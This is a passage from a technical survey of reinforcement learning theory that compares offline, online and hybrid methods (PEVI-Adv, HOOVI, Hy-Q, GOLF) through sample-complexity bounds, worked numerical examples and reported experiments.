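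The full guarantee is H^3 S C\*/ε² + H^5.5 S C\*/ε. The first term is larger only if ε is at most H^−2.5, about 0.003 for H = 10. With the same H, S = 100 and C\* = 2, an accuracy of ε = 0.1 gives 20 million episodes for the first term and 632 million for the second, before constants and logarithms. PEVI-Adv therefore settled the best possible rate only for very high accuracy. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) reached the same rate at about the same time.

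Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) removed the restriction in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that VI-LCB with a Bernstein penalty and a simpler way of dividing the data achieves the optimal rate for every ε up to H, without a reference function. Their bound has H^4 instead of H^3 because they count single transitions, and each episode contains H of them.

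### Running a known policy or exploring from scratch

In policy finetuning, the learner knows the probability of each action under the reference policy μ, and each run of μ counts as one episode, as does a run of any other policy. Offline and online methods can therefore be compared fairly by the number of episodes they use.

One option is to run μ for the whole budget and apply PEVI-Adv to the resulting data, which takes about H^3 S C\*/ε² episodes when ε is small. Another is to ignore μ and explore from scratch with UCBVI, the optimistic counterpart of VI-LCB, which takes about H^3 S A/ε² episodes. Running μ is the better option when C\* is smaller than A. For H = 10, S = 100 and A = 20, exploring takes about 2,000,000/ε² episodes, while running μ takes about 200,000/ε² if C\* = 2 and 5,000,000/ε² if C\* = 50.

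It seems plausible that a learner could beat both by starting from μ and exploring where μ looks doubtful. Xie and colleagues proved that this is impossible in the worst case. For any C\* of at least 2 and any ε up to 1/12, every learner needs at least a constant times

H^3 S min(C\*, A)/ε²

episodes on some problem where μ covers the optimal policy with coefficient C\*. The bound also holds for learners that know μ exactly and choose each episode in the light of all the previous ones.

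### A thousand small bandit problems

The proof embeds many bandit problems in one process. Each episode starts in one of S "bandit states", chosen at random, and has H steps at which decisions matter. At each of these steps, the process stays in its bandit state with probability 1 − 1/H and otherwise moves to a good or bad state, where it remains. If it is still in the bandit state after the H steps, it moves to the good or bad state with equal probability. Over the next H steps, the good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives 0.

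Most actions lead to the good and bad states with equal probability. But in each bandit state at each step, one action raises the probability of moving to the good state from 1/2 to 1/2 + τ. The learner has to find this action separately for each of the HS combinations of step and state, because the best action in one gives no information about the others.

The learner knows in advance that the best actions are always among the first K, where K is the smaller of A and C\* (rounded down). The policy μ chooses uniformly among those K actions, so it takes the best action with probability 1/K and covers the optimal policy with coefficient K. Because μ is the same in every environment of the family, it does not indicate which of the K actions is best.

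The number of episodes follows from a count of how much each one can reveal:

1. A trial of an action is informative only if the process moves, which happens once in H trials. Telling 1/2 + τ from 1/2 takes about 1/τ² moves, and hence about H/τ² trials of each action.
2. With K actions on the shortlist, each of the HS bandit problems requires about KH/τ² trials.
3. An episode allows at most one trial per step, and the random start spreads the episodes over S states. A budget of n episodes therefore provides at most about n/S trials for each bandit problem, so n must be about HSK/τ².
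4. A learner that gets a quarter of the bandit problems wrong loses at least τH/12. Setting this equal to ε gives τ = 12ε/H, and n is then of order H^3 S K/ε².

With H = 10, S = 100 and τ = 0.1, there are a thousand bandit problems. The best action leads to the good state 6% of the time and the bad state 4%, compared with 5% each for the other actions. For any learner limited to 6,250 episodes when K = 2, or 62,500 when K = 20, the expected loss is at least 1/12 in some environment of this family.

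Exploration helps little here because running μ already tries the shortlisted actions equally often. An adaptive learner could stop trying an action once it looked bad, but the theorem implies that this saves at most a constant factor and logarithmic factors. If C\* is larger than A, the shortlist contains every action and μ does not help.

### What the lower bound rules out

For small ε, the bound matches the better of the two simple options up to logarithmic factors. So in the worst case, the best method is either purely offline or purely online, depending on whether C\* is below A. A learner usually does not know C\*, but it can use half its episodes for each method and then run the two resulting policies to see which gets more reward. This comparison takes about H²/ε² episodes, far fewer than the learning itself.

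"Worst case" here means the hardest of all problems with a given C\*. Since C\* is a maximum, a policy that is mediocre everywhere can have the same coefficient as one that is excellent except in a single place. The proof uses a policy of the first kind, equally mediocre at every decision that matters, so mixing could still help with a policy of the second kind. Xie and colleagues suggested that single-policy concentrability may be such a strong assumption that it leaves an offline learner little to gain from exploring.

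The theorem also leaves out values of C\* below 2, where most records show expert decisions. Rashidinejad and colleagues studied this range in contextual bandits, which have many states but only one step. With S states and N records, their pessimistic rule has a loss of order √(S(C\* − 1)/N) + S/N. For 100 states and 10,000 records, that is about 0.11 when C\* = 2 and 0.01 when C\* = 1. For any C\* between 1 and 2, they also gave a problem where copying the most frequent action in each state has a loss of at least C\* − 1 however many records there are, because a wrong action can be the most frequent in some states.

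### When coverage stops partway

Xie and colleagues weakened the assumption about μ to find a case where mixing does help. Their weaker assumption, h\*-partial concentrability, requires the ratio of the optimal policy's occupancy to that of μ to be at most C for every step up to h\*, but the ratio is unrestricted afterwards. This allows missing coverage, since μ may never take the right actions in the later steps.

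In that case, as in the two-arm example, more records from μ do not help an offline learner. A learner that can run policies could instead follow μ up to step h\* and choose actions uniformly at random from then on. This makes the concentrability coefficient finite, but in the worst case it grows like A^(H−h\*).

Suppose a problem works like a combination lock, with three steps that the data doesn't cover. At each step, one of 20 actions is correct, and a wrong action ends the episode. Random choices get through all three steps once in 8,000 episodes on average. A learner that remembers which actions failed needs at most 58 episodes, because it takes at most 57 to eliminate the wrong actions and one more to succeed.

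### The two stages of HOOVI

The algorithm that Xie and colleagues designed for this setting is HOOVI, short for hybrid offline/online value iteration. It explores the end of the episode first and then learns the beginning from data:

1. In half of the episodes, follow μ up to step h\*. From there on, let an optimistic algorithm explore the remaining H − h\* steps as a shorter problem of its own.
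2. For every state at step h\* + 1, keep a lower bound on the value together with a policy that earns at least that much from there.
3. In the other half of the episodes, run μ up to step h\* and record what happens.
4. Apply PEVI-Adv to these records, planning backwards from step h\* with the lower bounds as the values of the states at step h\* + 1.

The final policy follows the result of PEVI-Adv up to step h\* and the result of the exploration after that.

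Exploring after μ works only if μ leads to the states the optimal policy reaches next. At step h\*, μ visits each of the optimal policy's state-action pairs at least 1/C times as often as that policy does, so it also reaches each of those next states at least 1/C times as often.

To join the two stages, pessimistic planning needs lower bounds on the values at step h\* + 1, but standard optimistic algorithms such as UCBVI provide only upper bounds. HOOVI therefore uses a variant that tracks both. For each state at that step, it averages the lower bounds from all the episodes that passed through the state. The policy for that state picks one of those episodes at random and acts as the algorithm did in it. Its expected reward is then at least the average lower bound, as the backward planning requires.

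For small ε, HOOVI needs about

[H² h\* S C + (H − h\*)³ S A C²]/ε²

episodes. The first term is the cost of learning h\* steps offline, with one factor of H replaced by h\*. The second is the cost of online learning with a horizon of H − h\*, multiplied by C². This multiplier appears because the exploration is accurate on average over the states where μ arrives, while the final loss depends on where the optimal policy arrives. Moving from one to the other can make the error C times as large. The exploration therefore has to be C times as accurate, which takes C² times as many episodes.

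### An example with ten steps

Let H = 10, S = 100, A = 20 and C = 2, and suppose μ covers the first nine steps. HOOVI's two terms are 100 × 9 × 100 × 2 = 180,000 and 1 × 100 × 20 × 4 = 8,000, for a total of 188,000/ε². Online learning takes 1,000 × 100 × 20 = 2,000,000/ε². If μ acts uniformly at random at the last step, its coefficient rises to 2 × 20 = 40, and offline learning takes 1,000 × 100 × 40 = 4,000,000/ε². The table repeats the calculation for other values of h\*. All these figures omit constants and logarithms.

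| Covered steps (h\*) | HOOVI, × 1/ε² | Online, × 1/ε² | Offline with uniform actions after h\*, × 1/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 188,000 | 2,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| 8 | 224,000 | 2,000,000 | 80 million |
| 7 | 356,000 | 2,000,000 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | 1,100,000 | 2,000,000 | 640 billion |
| 3 | 2,804,000 | 2,000,000 | 256 trillion |

HOOVI's advantage over online learning shrinks as the uncovered part gets longer, and disappears at h\* = 3. It also depends on the quality of μ. With nine covered steps and C = 20, HOOVI's figure is 2,600,000, so a learner would do better to ignore μ. In general, Xie and colleagues expect HOOVI to outperform online learning when C is much smaller than A and the uncovered share of the episode is much smaller than C^(−2/3), which is 0.63 for C = 2.

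The comparison with online learning is solid, because 2,000,000 is also a lower bound, up to constants, for learners without μ. The offline figure in the first row is probably too high, because it applies the coefficient of 40 to all ten steps although only the last has such thin coverage. The growth in the rows below reflects a real obstacle, as the combination lock shows.

### The accuracy condition

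HOOVI's bound holds when ε is at most the smaller of h\*^(−2.5) and C/S. With nine covered steps, these are 1/243 and 1/50, so ε must be at most 1/243, while the total reward can be as high as 10. At ε = 1/243, 188,000/ε² is about 11 billion episodes, and the online figure is about 118 billion.

The bound leaves out terms that become important for larger ε. At ε = 0.1, these terms from the full proof add about 570 million episodes to HOOVI's 19 million, while the main term for online learning is 200 million. The theorem therefore establishes that mixing helps when the policy must be nearly perfect, but it does not show a gain at the accuracy most applications would accept. This may be a weakness of the analysis more than of mixing itself, since a similar condition on PEVI-Adv turned out to be unnecessary.

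### Why the two theorems are compatible

With uniform actions at the last step, μ has a coefficient of 40, so min(C\*, A) is 20 and the lower bound is of order 2,000,000/ε². HOOVI needs only 188,000/ε² in this example, which at first seems to violate the bound.

But the lower bound is for the hardest problem with a coefficient of 40, where the learner has to choose among all 20 actions at every step where decisions matter. In the example, the learner has good guidance for nine steps and none for the remaining one. HOOVI uses this difference between steps, which a single coefficient for the whole episode does not capture.

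The lower bound also shows that HOOVI can't be improved much in this example. Policies that cover all ten steps with a coefficient of 2 also satisfy the weaker assumption, and for them every learner needs at least a constant times 200,000/ε² episodes. HOOVI's figure is about the same, so leaving one step uncovered at the end adds almost nothing to the number of episodes needed.

However, how much HOOVI benefits from μ depends on where the gap falls. If μ failed at the first step and covered the other nine perfectly, h\* would be 0 and HOOVI could not use μ's coverage of those nine steps. Li and colleagues removed this limitation in 2023 with a method that allows the data to miss some fraction of the optimal policy's occupancy at any step. All these results still assume a table of states, and *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (2025) notes that the work on policy finetuning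 does not consider function approximation.

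## Hybrid Q-learning, which needs neither pessimism nor planned exploration, 2022

For problems with few states, Xie and colleagues had shown that exploration helps little in the worst case once the data cover a good policy throughout the episode. In large state spaces, computing time is also a problem. The known methods for partial coverage had to search through whole sets of functions or policies, which is infeasible when those sets are large. In *Hybrid RL*, first circulated in 2022, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed that a learner with both a dataset and access to the environment can avoid such searches. Their algorithm, Hy-Q (short for hybrid Q-learning and pronounced "haiku"), repeatedly runs fitted Q-iteration on a growing dataset.

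### The algorithm line by line

Hy-Q takes a function class for each of the H steps, a number of rounds T, and T offline records for each step. The records can be separate transitions and don't have to form complete episodes.

1. Start with a Q-function that is zero everywhere.
2. Take the greedy policy of the current Q-function.
3. Run this policy and add one new record for each step to the online data.
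4. Fit a new Q-function by fitted Q-iteration, using the offline records and all the online records so far.
5. Go back to line 2 until T rounds are over. The final policy picks one of the T greedy policies at random and follows it for the whole episode.

The regression targets include no penalty for rare actions and no bonus for untried ones.

The two-state process, where the best policy switches to Right and then stays, shows what the online records add. If the offline records never include switching at step 2, the fit may assign an arbitrary value, such as 1, to switching in Right, and an offline learner would keep this error. Hy-Q runs the resulting policy, reaches Right four times in five, gets no reward for switching there and adds that record to its data. The next fit assigns 0 to switching in Right and 0.75 to staying, so the new greedy policy stays. If the arbitrary value had been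 0.3, the greedy policy would have stayed in Right anyway, and the error would have done no harm.

### The Bellman error transfer coefficient

Song and colleagues measure coverage by how well small errors on the data guarantee small errors along a policy's path. Write Tf for the result of applying one step of dynamic programming to a function f, μ for the data distribution and E for an average. The Bellman error transfer coefficient of a policy π is

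C_π = max over f of [ Σ_h E_π(Tf − f) ] / √[ Σ_h E_μ(Tf − f)² ],

or 0 if this is negative. The numerator adds up how far f undervalues the actions along π's path, and the denominator is the size of f's errors on the data. If C_π = 2 and the denominator is 0.01, f can undervalue π by at most 0.02.

Suppose a problem has one step, the class contains all functions, and the good action makes up a quarter of the data. A function that is wrong by 0.1 on that action alone has a numerator of 0.1 and a denominator of 0.05, so C_π is 2, the square root of the concentrability of 4. With H steps, C_π is at most √(H × concentrability). Song and colleagues omit the factor H from this bound, but it is necessary. For example, if π itself produced the data and f falls short of Tf by 0.01 at each of 100 steps, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 0.1, so C_π is at least 10 although the concentrability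 is 1.

The transfer coefficient can also be finite when concentrability is infinite, because it takes the function class into account. If every function in the class assigns action B exactly twice the value of action A, records of A alone determine both values, and the coefficient for choosing B is 2. In the earlier two-arm example, the class allows different values of B for the same value of A, so records of A provide no information about B and the coefficient is infinite.

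### Bilinear rank

The guarantee also depends on a property of the environment that Du and colleagues had defined in 2021 for online learning. Take two functions f and g from the class, run the greedy policy of f, and average the Bellman error of g over the states and actions that this policy visits at step h. The averages for all pairs form an enormous matrix, with a row for each f and a column for each g. The bilinear rank is at most d if, at every step, vectors X(f) and W(g) with d entries exist such that

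|average Bellman error of g along the path of f| = |X(f) · W(g)|.

The learner doesn't need to know these vectors. In a table of states, X(f) can list the occupancies of f's greedy policy and W(g) the Bellman errors of g, so the rank is at most the number of state-action pairs, which is four in the two-state process. If the class consists of linear functions of d features and is Bellman complete, the Bellman error is also linear in the features. X(f) is then the average feature vector along the path, and the rank is at most d regardless of the number of states.

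A low rank limits how often wrong values can mislead a greedy learner. Consider a bandit with a million arms, a function class that allows any combination of values, and a dataset that contains only the best arm, which always gives a reward of 0.9. The rank is a million, and Hy-Q may try every other arm once, since the fitted function may assign each of them a value of 1 until the data include a reward from that arm. A pessimistic offline learner would choose the best arm immediately. Hy-Q therefore needs a condition on the environment that a pessimistic learner does not.

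### The guarantee

Suppose that the function class is realizable and Bellman complete, the bilinear rank is d, and the total reward is between 0 and V_max. Song and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total loss over T rounds relative to any policy π is at most of order

max(C_π, 1) × V_max × H × √(d T log(|F|/δ)),

up to further logarithmic factors. The average loss per round therefore shrinks like 1/√T. If C_π for the optimal policy is at least 1, Hy-Q finds a policy within ε of the best from about

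C_π² V_max² H³ d log(|F|/δ) / ε²

records, offline and online together. For example, take H = 10, V_max = 1, d = 4, C_π = 2, a logarithm of 14 and ε = 0.1. The formula then gives about 2.2 million rounds with ten online records each, before constants and logarithms. That is a lot for such a small problem, but the number of states doesn't appear in the bound.

The bound holds for all policies π at once, so the learner doesn't need to know which ones the data cover. But it only guarantees that Hy-Q matches the best covered policy, so Hy-Q can replace planned exploration when coverage is partial but not when it is missing. In the two-arm example, if the fitted value of B is 0.2, Hy-Q keeps choosing A and never observes B's reward of 0.8, whereas an optimistic learner would try B.

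Song's slides for a talk, also titled *Hybrid RL*, give a slightly stronger result. Because each regression includes the online records, Hy-Q also competes with policies that the offline data and the paths of the learned policies together cover. This helps when a very good policy lies close to the data, but the learner cannot count on this benefit in advance.

### Why each round succeeds or yields new information

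The proof starts from the kind of inequality that explained why fitted Q-iteration needs all-policy coverage. Let f_t be the fitted function in round t, v_t the value it assigns to the start, and π_t its greedy policy. The loss relative to a covered policy π splits into two gaps:

V(π) − V(π_t) = [V(π) − v_t] + [v_t − V(π_t)].

The left-hand gap is how much the fit undervalues π, which is at most the sum of the average errors Tf_t − f_t along π's path. The right-hand gap is how much the fit overvalues the learner's own policy, π_t, which equals the sum of the average errors f_t − Tf_t along π_t's path.

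Pessimism and optimism each remove one of these gaps. A pessimistic estimate is never higher than the true value of the output policy, so the data only have to limit undervaluation. With optimism, the estimate is never lower than the optimal value, which leaves overvaluation for exploration to reduce. Hy-Q uses offline data to limit undervaluation and exploration to reduce overvaluation.

| Method | Undervaluation of the good policy | Overvaluation of the learner's own policy |
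|---|---|---|
| Offline learning with pessimism | Small, because the data cover the good policy | None |
| Online learning with optimism | None | Shrinks as the learner explores |
| Hy-Q | Small, because the data cover the good policy | Shrinks as the learner explores |

Undervaluation is small in every round. Bellman completeness ensures that the function class contains the correct answer to each regression, so with T offline records the average squared Bellman error on the offline distribution is at most ε = 256 V_max² log(2HT|F|/δ)/T at each step. The undervaluation of π is therefore at most C_π√(Hε), where C_π is the transfer coefficient.

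Coverage of π does not limit overvaluation, since π_t may follow a different path. But the regression also includes records from π_1 to π_(t−1), so f_t has small errors along all of their paths. If the path of π_t resembles theirs, f_t is accurate there too, and π_t is almost as good as π. Otherwise, the new records cover something that the earlier ones did not.

The bilinear rank limits how often a new path can differ from the earlier ones. Suppose first that the regressions leave no error on earlier paths. Then W(f_t) is perpendicular to X(f_1), …, X(f_(t−1)) at every step. If f_t still has an error along its own path at step h, X(f_t) cannot be a linear combination of the earlier vectors. In d dimensions this can happen at most d times for each step, so at most dH rounds can have such an error. With noisy data, a standard result called the elliptical potential lemma replaces this count.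 It implies that the overvaluations over T rounds sum to order H√(dT), ignoring V_max and logarithmic factors, so their average goes to zero as T grows.

### Two functions that fit the data equally well

Song and colleagues use an example from earlier work by Zhan and colleagues and by Chen and Jiang to explain why offline methods can fail under the same coverage. The example has three states, A, B and C, two actions, L and R, and two steps. Every episode starts in A, where L leads to B, R leads to C, and neither action gives a reward. In B, both actions give a reward of 1. In C, one action gives 1 and the other gives 0, but the learner doesn't know which.

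The function class contains only f₁, the optimal Q-function when R is the good action in C, and f₂, the optimal Q-function when L is. Both assign a value of 1 to both actions in A, because a learner that knew the good action in C would earn 1 there too. The class is Bellman complete. The data cover A and B, the only states visited by the optimal policy that starts with L, but include no actions taken in C.

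Suppose R is the good action in C. The functions f₁ and f₂ agree on A and B, so they fit the data equally well, and fitted Q-iteration may return f₂. The greedy policy for f₂ has a tie in A. If the policy chooses R there, it enters C, chooses L and earns 0 instead of 1. More data from A and B would not help.

Hy-Q makes this mistake at most once. When it visits C, it records a reward of 0 for L, where f₂ predicted 1. From then on, f₁, unlike f₂, fits the data perfectly, and the greedy policy of f₁ gets a reward of 1 however it breaks the tie.

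But the offline learner did not need this information. The records already show that L leads to B and that B gives a reward of 1, so a learner that stays inside the data gets the maximum reward. VI-LCB, the pessimistic method for tables, does this automatically because it assigns C a value of 0 for lack of records. Even copying L from an expert's records would work. The example therefore proves a separation only for algorithms that fit a function and act greedily, not for offline learning in general. Liu and colleagues gave the first lower bound for every offline learner in this setting in 2026.

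Song and colleagues acknowledge that offline methods can also avoid the problem by making stronger assumptions. One is a gap, meaning that the best action in each state is better than the others by a fixed amount. If the good action in C gave a reward of only 0.9, both functions would prefer L in A and the tie would disappear. Another is Bellman completeness for every policy, which is much stronger than requiring it only for the greedy choice of action.

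A learner cannot always stay inside the data, though. Song gives an example in which every policy available to the learner has a small probability of making a mistake at the first step. One of two actions then leads back to the good path, but the data do not show which one. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each worth a reward of 1, and the mistake has a probability of 1%. An offline learner has to guess the recovery action. If it guesses wrong, which happens with probability 1/2, it loses nearly 100 in reward in 1% of episodes, or about 1 per episode on average. A hybrid learner finds the recovery action after a few mistakes and then loses only about 0.01 per episode. In general, the loss is of order H²ε for the offline learner and Hε for the hybrid learner, where H is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the average error per step that the learner's class of policies makes unavoidable.

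### What least squares saves in computing time

Hy-Q solves H regressions per round and has no other difficult computation. If the class consists of linear functions with bounded weights, each regression is a convex problem that standard methods solve in time polynomial in the number of features. The learner must also find the action with the highest fitted value, which is easy when there are few actions. With neural networks, nobody can guarantee the best fit, so the theorem assumes a subroutine that finds it.

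Pessimism with a function class requires a harder search. For each policy, the learner has to find the lowest value that any function consistent with the data assigns to it, then choose the policy whose lowest value is highest. Optimistic methods also have to search all the functions that fit the data. With linear functions, a learner can instead add an exploration bonus to each action's value, but finding the action with the highest total can be NP-hard when there are many actions.

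Song and colleagues wrote that, under their assumptions, no efficient algorithm was known for purely offline or purely online learning. This described the state of knowledge in 2022 but did not prove a computational separation.

The closest proof at the time concerned online learning. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) studied problems in which the optimal values of both states and actions are linear in known features. A polynomial number of samples is enough to solve these problems, but the paper proved that no algorithm can solve them in polynomial time unless NP = RP, even with two actions and deterministic transitions. NP = RP would mean that randomized algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

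Their proof turns 3-SAT into a game. 3-SAT is the logic problem of setting variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds, where each clause involves up to three variables. A state of the game is one complete setting of the variables. At each step the learner sees a clause that fails and chooses which of its variables to flip, and at least one of the choices brings it closer to the solution. Reaching the solution gives a large reward. If time runs out first, the learner gets a reward so rarely that a fast algorithm almost certainly receives only zero rewards. A learner that quickly found a good policy for every such game would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

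Records of the optimal policy would remove the difficulty, because the policy's path ends in a state that contains the solution. A dataset can therefore save computing time even when samples are plentiful, because whoever produced the data has already done the search.

Stronger bounds came from assuming the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that even randomized algorithms need exponential time for 3-SAT. The 2022 paper used it to derive a quasi-polynomial lower bound on running time. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, raised the bound to exponential in roughly the fourth root of the number of features or of the horizon, whichever is smaller. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm for 3-SAT. Lance Fortnow (October 2026), in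 *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reported that the result came with a machine-checked proof, and Anthropic (October 2026) published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. These algorithms also refute the randomized version, so both bounds have lost their support. The result that assumes only that NP differs from RP still stands, because neither algorithm runs in polynomial time.

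These bounds don't settle the question for Hy-Q's setting because they do not assume Bellman completeness. For linear functions, completeness makes a large difference. *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (2024) gives an online algorithm that needs (Hd|A|/ε)^O(|A|) samples and computing time, where |A| is the number of actions. It uses exploration bonuses that keep the regression targets linear. The bound is polynomial for any fixed number of actions, so the statement from 2022 no longer applies to that case. But the exponent grows with the number of actions, whereas Hy-Q can handle very many actions as long as the one with the highest value is easy to find.

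The evidence for a computational gap is stronger for block MDPs, which have a few hidden states and in which each observation, such as an image, belongs to exactly one of them. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, constructed block MDPs that no efficient online algorithm can solve, even with a subroutine for the associated regression problem. Their proof assumes that learning parities with noise, a well-known problem in cryptography, is hard. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not directly affect this result. A variant of Hy-Q covers block MDPs and, given suitable data, needs only regressions. This comes close to a proof that data save computation, but a full separation would also have to show that Hy-Q's regressions are no harder than those in the lower bound.

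### A lock with a hundred steps

Song and colleagues tested Hy-Q on a combination lock, a block MDP that other researchers had designed to make exploration hard. It has 100 steps, each with ten actions and three hidden states, two good and one bad. In a good state, one action leads to either of the next two good states with equal probability, and the other nine lead to the bad state, where the learner stays for the rest of the episode. Random actions therefore reach the end on the good path with a probability of 10^(−100). Reaching the end this way gives a reward of 1, but falling off the path gives 0.1, which can lead a short-sighted learner to give up early. The learner sees only a noisy, scrambled vector instead of the hidden state.

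One dataset, "optimal trajectory", came from an optimal policy modified to act randomly at the middle step and 1% of the time at other steps. About 4% of these episodes are still on the good path at the end, which gives a C* of roughly 25. The other, "optimal occupancy", took states from the optimal policy's path but chose actions uniformly at random, which gives a C* of 10. It is harder to use because how often an action appears is unrelated to its quality.

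With 500,000 offline samples and at most 25 million online samples, Hy-Q solved the lock from either dataset. Even counting the offline samples, it used between a tenth and a fifth as many as BRIEE, which was the best online method for this problem at the time and also has a theoretical guarantee. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, failed on both datasets.

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a popular offline method, solved the lock from the trajectory data with about as many samples as Hy-Q used in total, but failed on the occupancy data. CQL applies pessimism by lowering the values of actions that are rare in the data. The actions in the occupancy data are uniformly random, so none is rarer than the others, the penalty is constant, and CQL reduces to ordinary fitted Q-iteration. CQL failed even though Song and colleagues tuned it with online tests and reported its best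 result. Like the three-state example, this failure doesn't show that every form of pessimism would fail. The occupancy data contain no actions taken in bad states, so a method that penalized unfamiliar states, and not just rare actions, could have learned to stay on the good path.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The other test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player must take long sequences of actions before scoring any points. The learner saw only images of the screen, and with probability 0.25 the game repeated the previous action instead of the new one. Song and colleagues trained an expert that scored about 6,400 points, then built three datasets in which 100%, 80% or 50% of the transitions came from this expert and the rest from a random policy. The hybrid methods got 100,000 of these transitions, and the purely offline methods got a million.

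| Method | All expert data | 80% expert data | 50% expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Q | Good | Good | Good |
| DQfD (hybrid, built for demonstrations) | Good | Weaker | Failed |
| Behaviour cloning | Good | Good | Failed |
| CQL | Failed | Failed | Failed |

DQfD and behaviour cloning treat the records as examples to copy, so they got worse as the share of random play rose. Hy-Q uses the same records only to estimate values, so it can also learn from bad actions. Hy-Q needed about a tenth as many online samples as Random Network Distillation (RND), an online method that rewards the learner for reaching unfamiliar screens.

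That saving does not account for the work of producing the data. Song and colleagues had trained their expert with RND, so someone starting without a dataset would have to do that training first. The version of Hy-Q used for this game differed from the one in the theorem. It trained a neural network on small batches with several standard improvements, and took random actions at a rate that fell from 25% to 0.1%. The results show that the basic idea worked at that scale, but they don't test the theorem's assumptions.

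### Whether to keep the offline data

Song and colleagues concluded from their analysis that a learner should keep using the offline data throughout training. A learner that starts from the offline data and then switches to online records alone may lose what it learned from them. This can happen even in the two-state process. Suppose the learner has tried switching in Right, received no reward, and now fits a new Q-function to its online records only. Those records contain no example of staying in Right, so the fit may value staying there at 0 too. Staying in Left then looks better, and the learner may settle for 0.25 instead of 0.65. If the regression still includes the offline records, the value of staying in Right remains 0.75.

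The right weight for the offline data is less clear. The bound on undervaluation depends on the number of offline records in the regression, not their share, so adding online records does not weaken it. But the share does matter for a network trained on small random batches, because the network can drift if offline records rarely appear. Song and colleagues recommend a fixed and substantial proportion, although in *Montezuma's Revenge* they got better results by lowering it from 20% to 1%.

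*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) introduces Warm Start Reinforcement Learning (WSRL), which goes further by discarding the offline data after pretraining. WSRL first trains a policy and a value function offline. It then runs the pretrained policy for a few episodes, stores these as the first online records, and continues with an ordinary online algorithm without pessimism or any constraint on the policy.

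This doesn't contradict the theorem for Hy-Q. The proof needs every regression to include records that cover a good policy, but they need not come from the original dataset. If the pretrained policy is good, its own episodes cover it as well as any data could. Hy-Q also differs in how it uses the dataset. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places it among the methods that skip offline pretraining and mix the dataset into online training from the start. Such a method has no pretrained network to preserve what the data contained, so discarding the records would lose all of that information.

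The advice is therefore sound for Hy-Q but not for all fine-tuning. Dropping the offline data should be safe when offline training has already produced a good policy. CQL and behaviour cloning both failed to produce one on the half-random data from *Montezuma's Revenge*, so a warm-up with either policy would have recorded mostly poor play. The original dataset, by contrast, contained 50,000 expert transitions.

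## Coverability and the efficiency of online exploration, 2022

Hy-Q works because it starts with data that cover a good policy. In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Xie and colleagues studied whether a learner with no data can explore more easily in environments where a good dataset could exist. They found that it can if the dataset would cover every policy, even if the learner doesn't know what the dataset would look like. Two weaker kinds of coverage that are useful offline don't make online exploration easier.

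### Coverability as a sum of occupancies

Coverability is the best all-policy concentrability that any data distribution could achieve in a given environment:

C_cov = min over μ of [ max over π, h, s, a of d_π(h, s, a) / μ(h, s, a) ]

The policies π are those the learner might run, namely the greedy policies of the functions in its class. Xie and colleagues proved that coverability equals the largest value, over all steps h, of a sum they call cumulative reachability, so finding it doesn't require a search through all possible data distributions. Cumulative reachability at step h is the sum, over all states and actions, of the highest occupancy that any policy achieves for that state and action at that step.

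In the two-state process, the highest occupancies at step 2 are 0.8 for each of the two actions in Right and 1 for each of the two in Left, which add up to 3.6. The total for step 1 is 2, so coverability is 3.6 if the learner may run any policy. The records with rare switching had a concentrability of 20, so they were far from the best possible dataset.

In the first half of the proof, a distribution μ achieves a ratio of C, so each highest occupancy is at most C times the matching share in μ. These shares add up to 1, so the highest occupancies add up to at most C. The second half sets μ in proportion to the highest occupancies, which keeps every policy's ratio at or below their sum. In the example, this μ gives 22% to each action in Right and 28% to each in Left, and no policy's ratio exceeds 3.6.

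The sum is large when different policies lead to different places, as in the tree with a million leaves. A place adds little to the sum if no policy reaches it often. Suppose an episode leads to a rare state with probability 0.01 and otherwise to a common state, where all policies act alike. Even if the rare state has 100 actions, the sum is only 100 × 0.01 + 0.99 = 1.99.

### The GOLF algorithm

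Xie and colleagues did not need a new algorithm for their result. They gave a new analysis of GOLF, which Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi had introduced in 2021. GOLF needs a Bellman-complete function class and runs as follows:

1. Start with every function in the class as a candidate.
2. Pick the candidate that predicts the highest total reward from the start.
3. Run its greedy policy for one episode and add the records to the data.
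4. Rebuild the set of candidates. For each function f and each step, compute regression targets from f's own values at the next step, as in fitted Q-iteration. Compare f's total squared error on these targets with the lowest that any function in the class achieves. If the difference is at most a threshold β at every step, f is a candidate.
5. Go back to line 2 until T episodes are over. The final policy picks one of the T greedy policies at random.

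The comparison in line 4 removes the variance from the environment's randomness. In the two-state process, even the correct estimate of 0.65 for switching at step 1 has an average squared error of 0.04 because of this variance. Hardly any function does better, so Q\* remains a candidate. A function that is correct at step 2 but gives 0.85 for switching has an average squared error of 0.08, an excess of 0.04 per record. If β is 20, about 500 records of switching rule this function out. Completeness ensures that the class contains the right answer to compare with.

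Xie and colleagues scaled rewards so that an episode's total is at most 1, and set β to a constant times log(TH|F|/δ). They proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret over T episodes is at most of order

H × √(C_cov × T × log(TH|F|/δ) × log T).

GOLF therefore finds a policy within ε of the best in about H² C_cov log|F| / ε² episodes, up to further logarithmic factors. With H = 10, C_cov = 6, log|F| = 14 and ε = 0.1, this is 840,000 episodes, ignoring constants. The number of states does not appear in the bound. The rate is optimal for contextual bandits, so no analysis can improve it in general.

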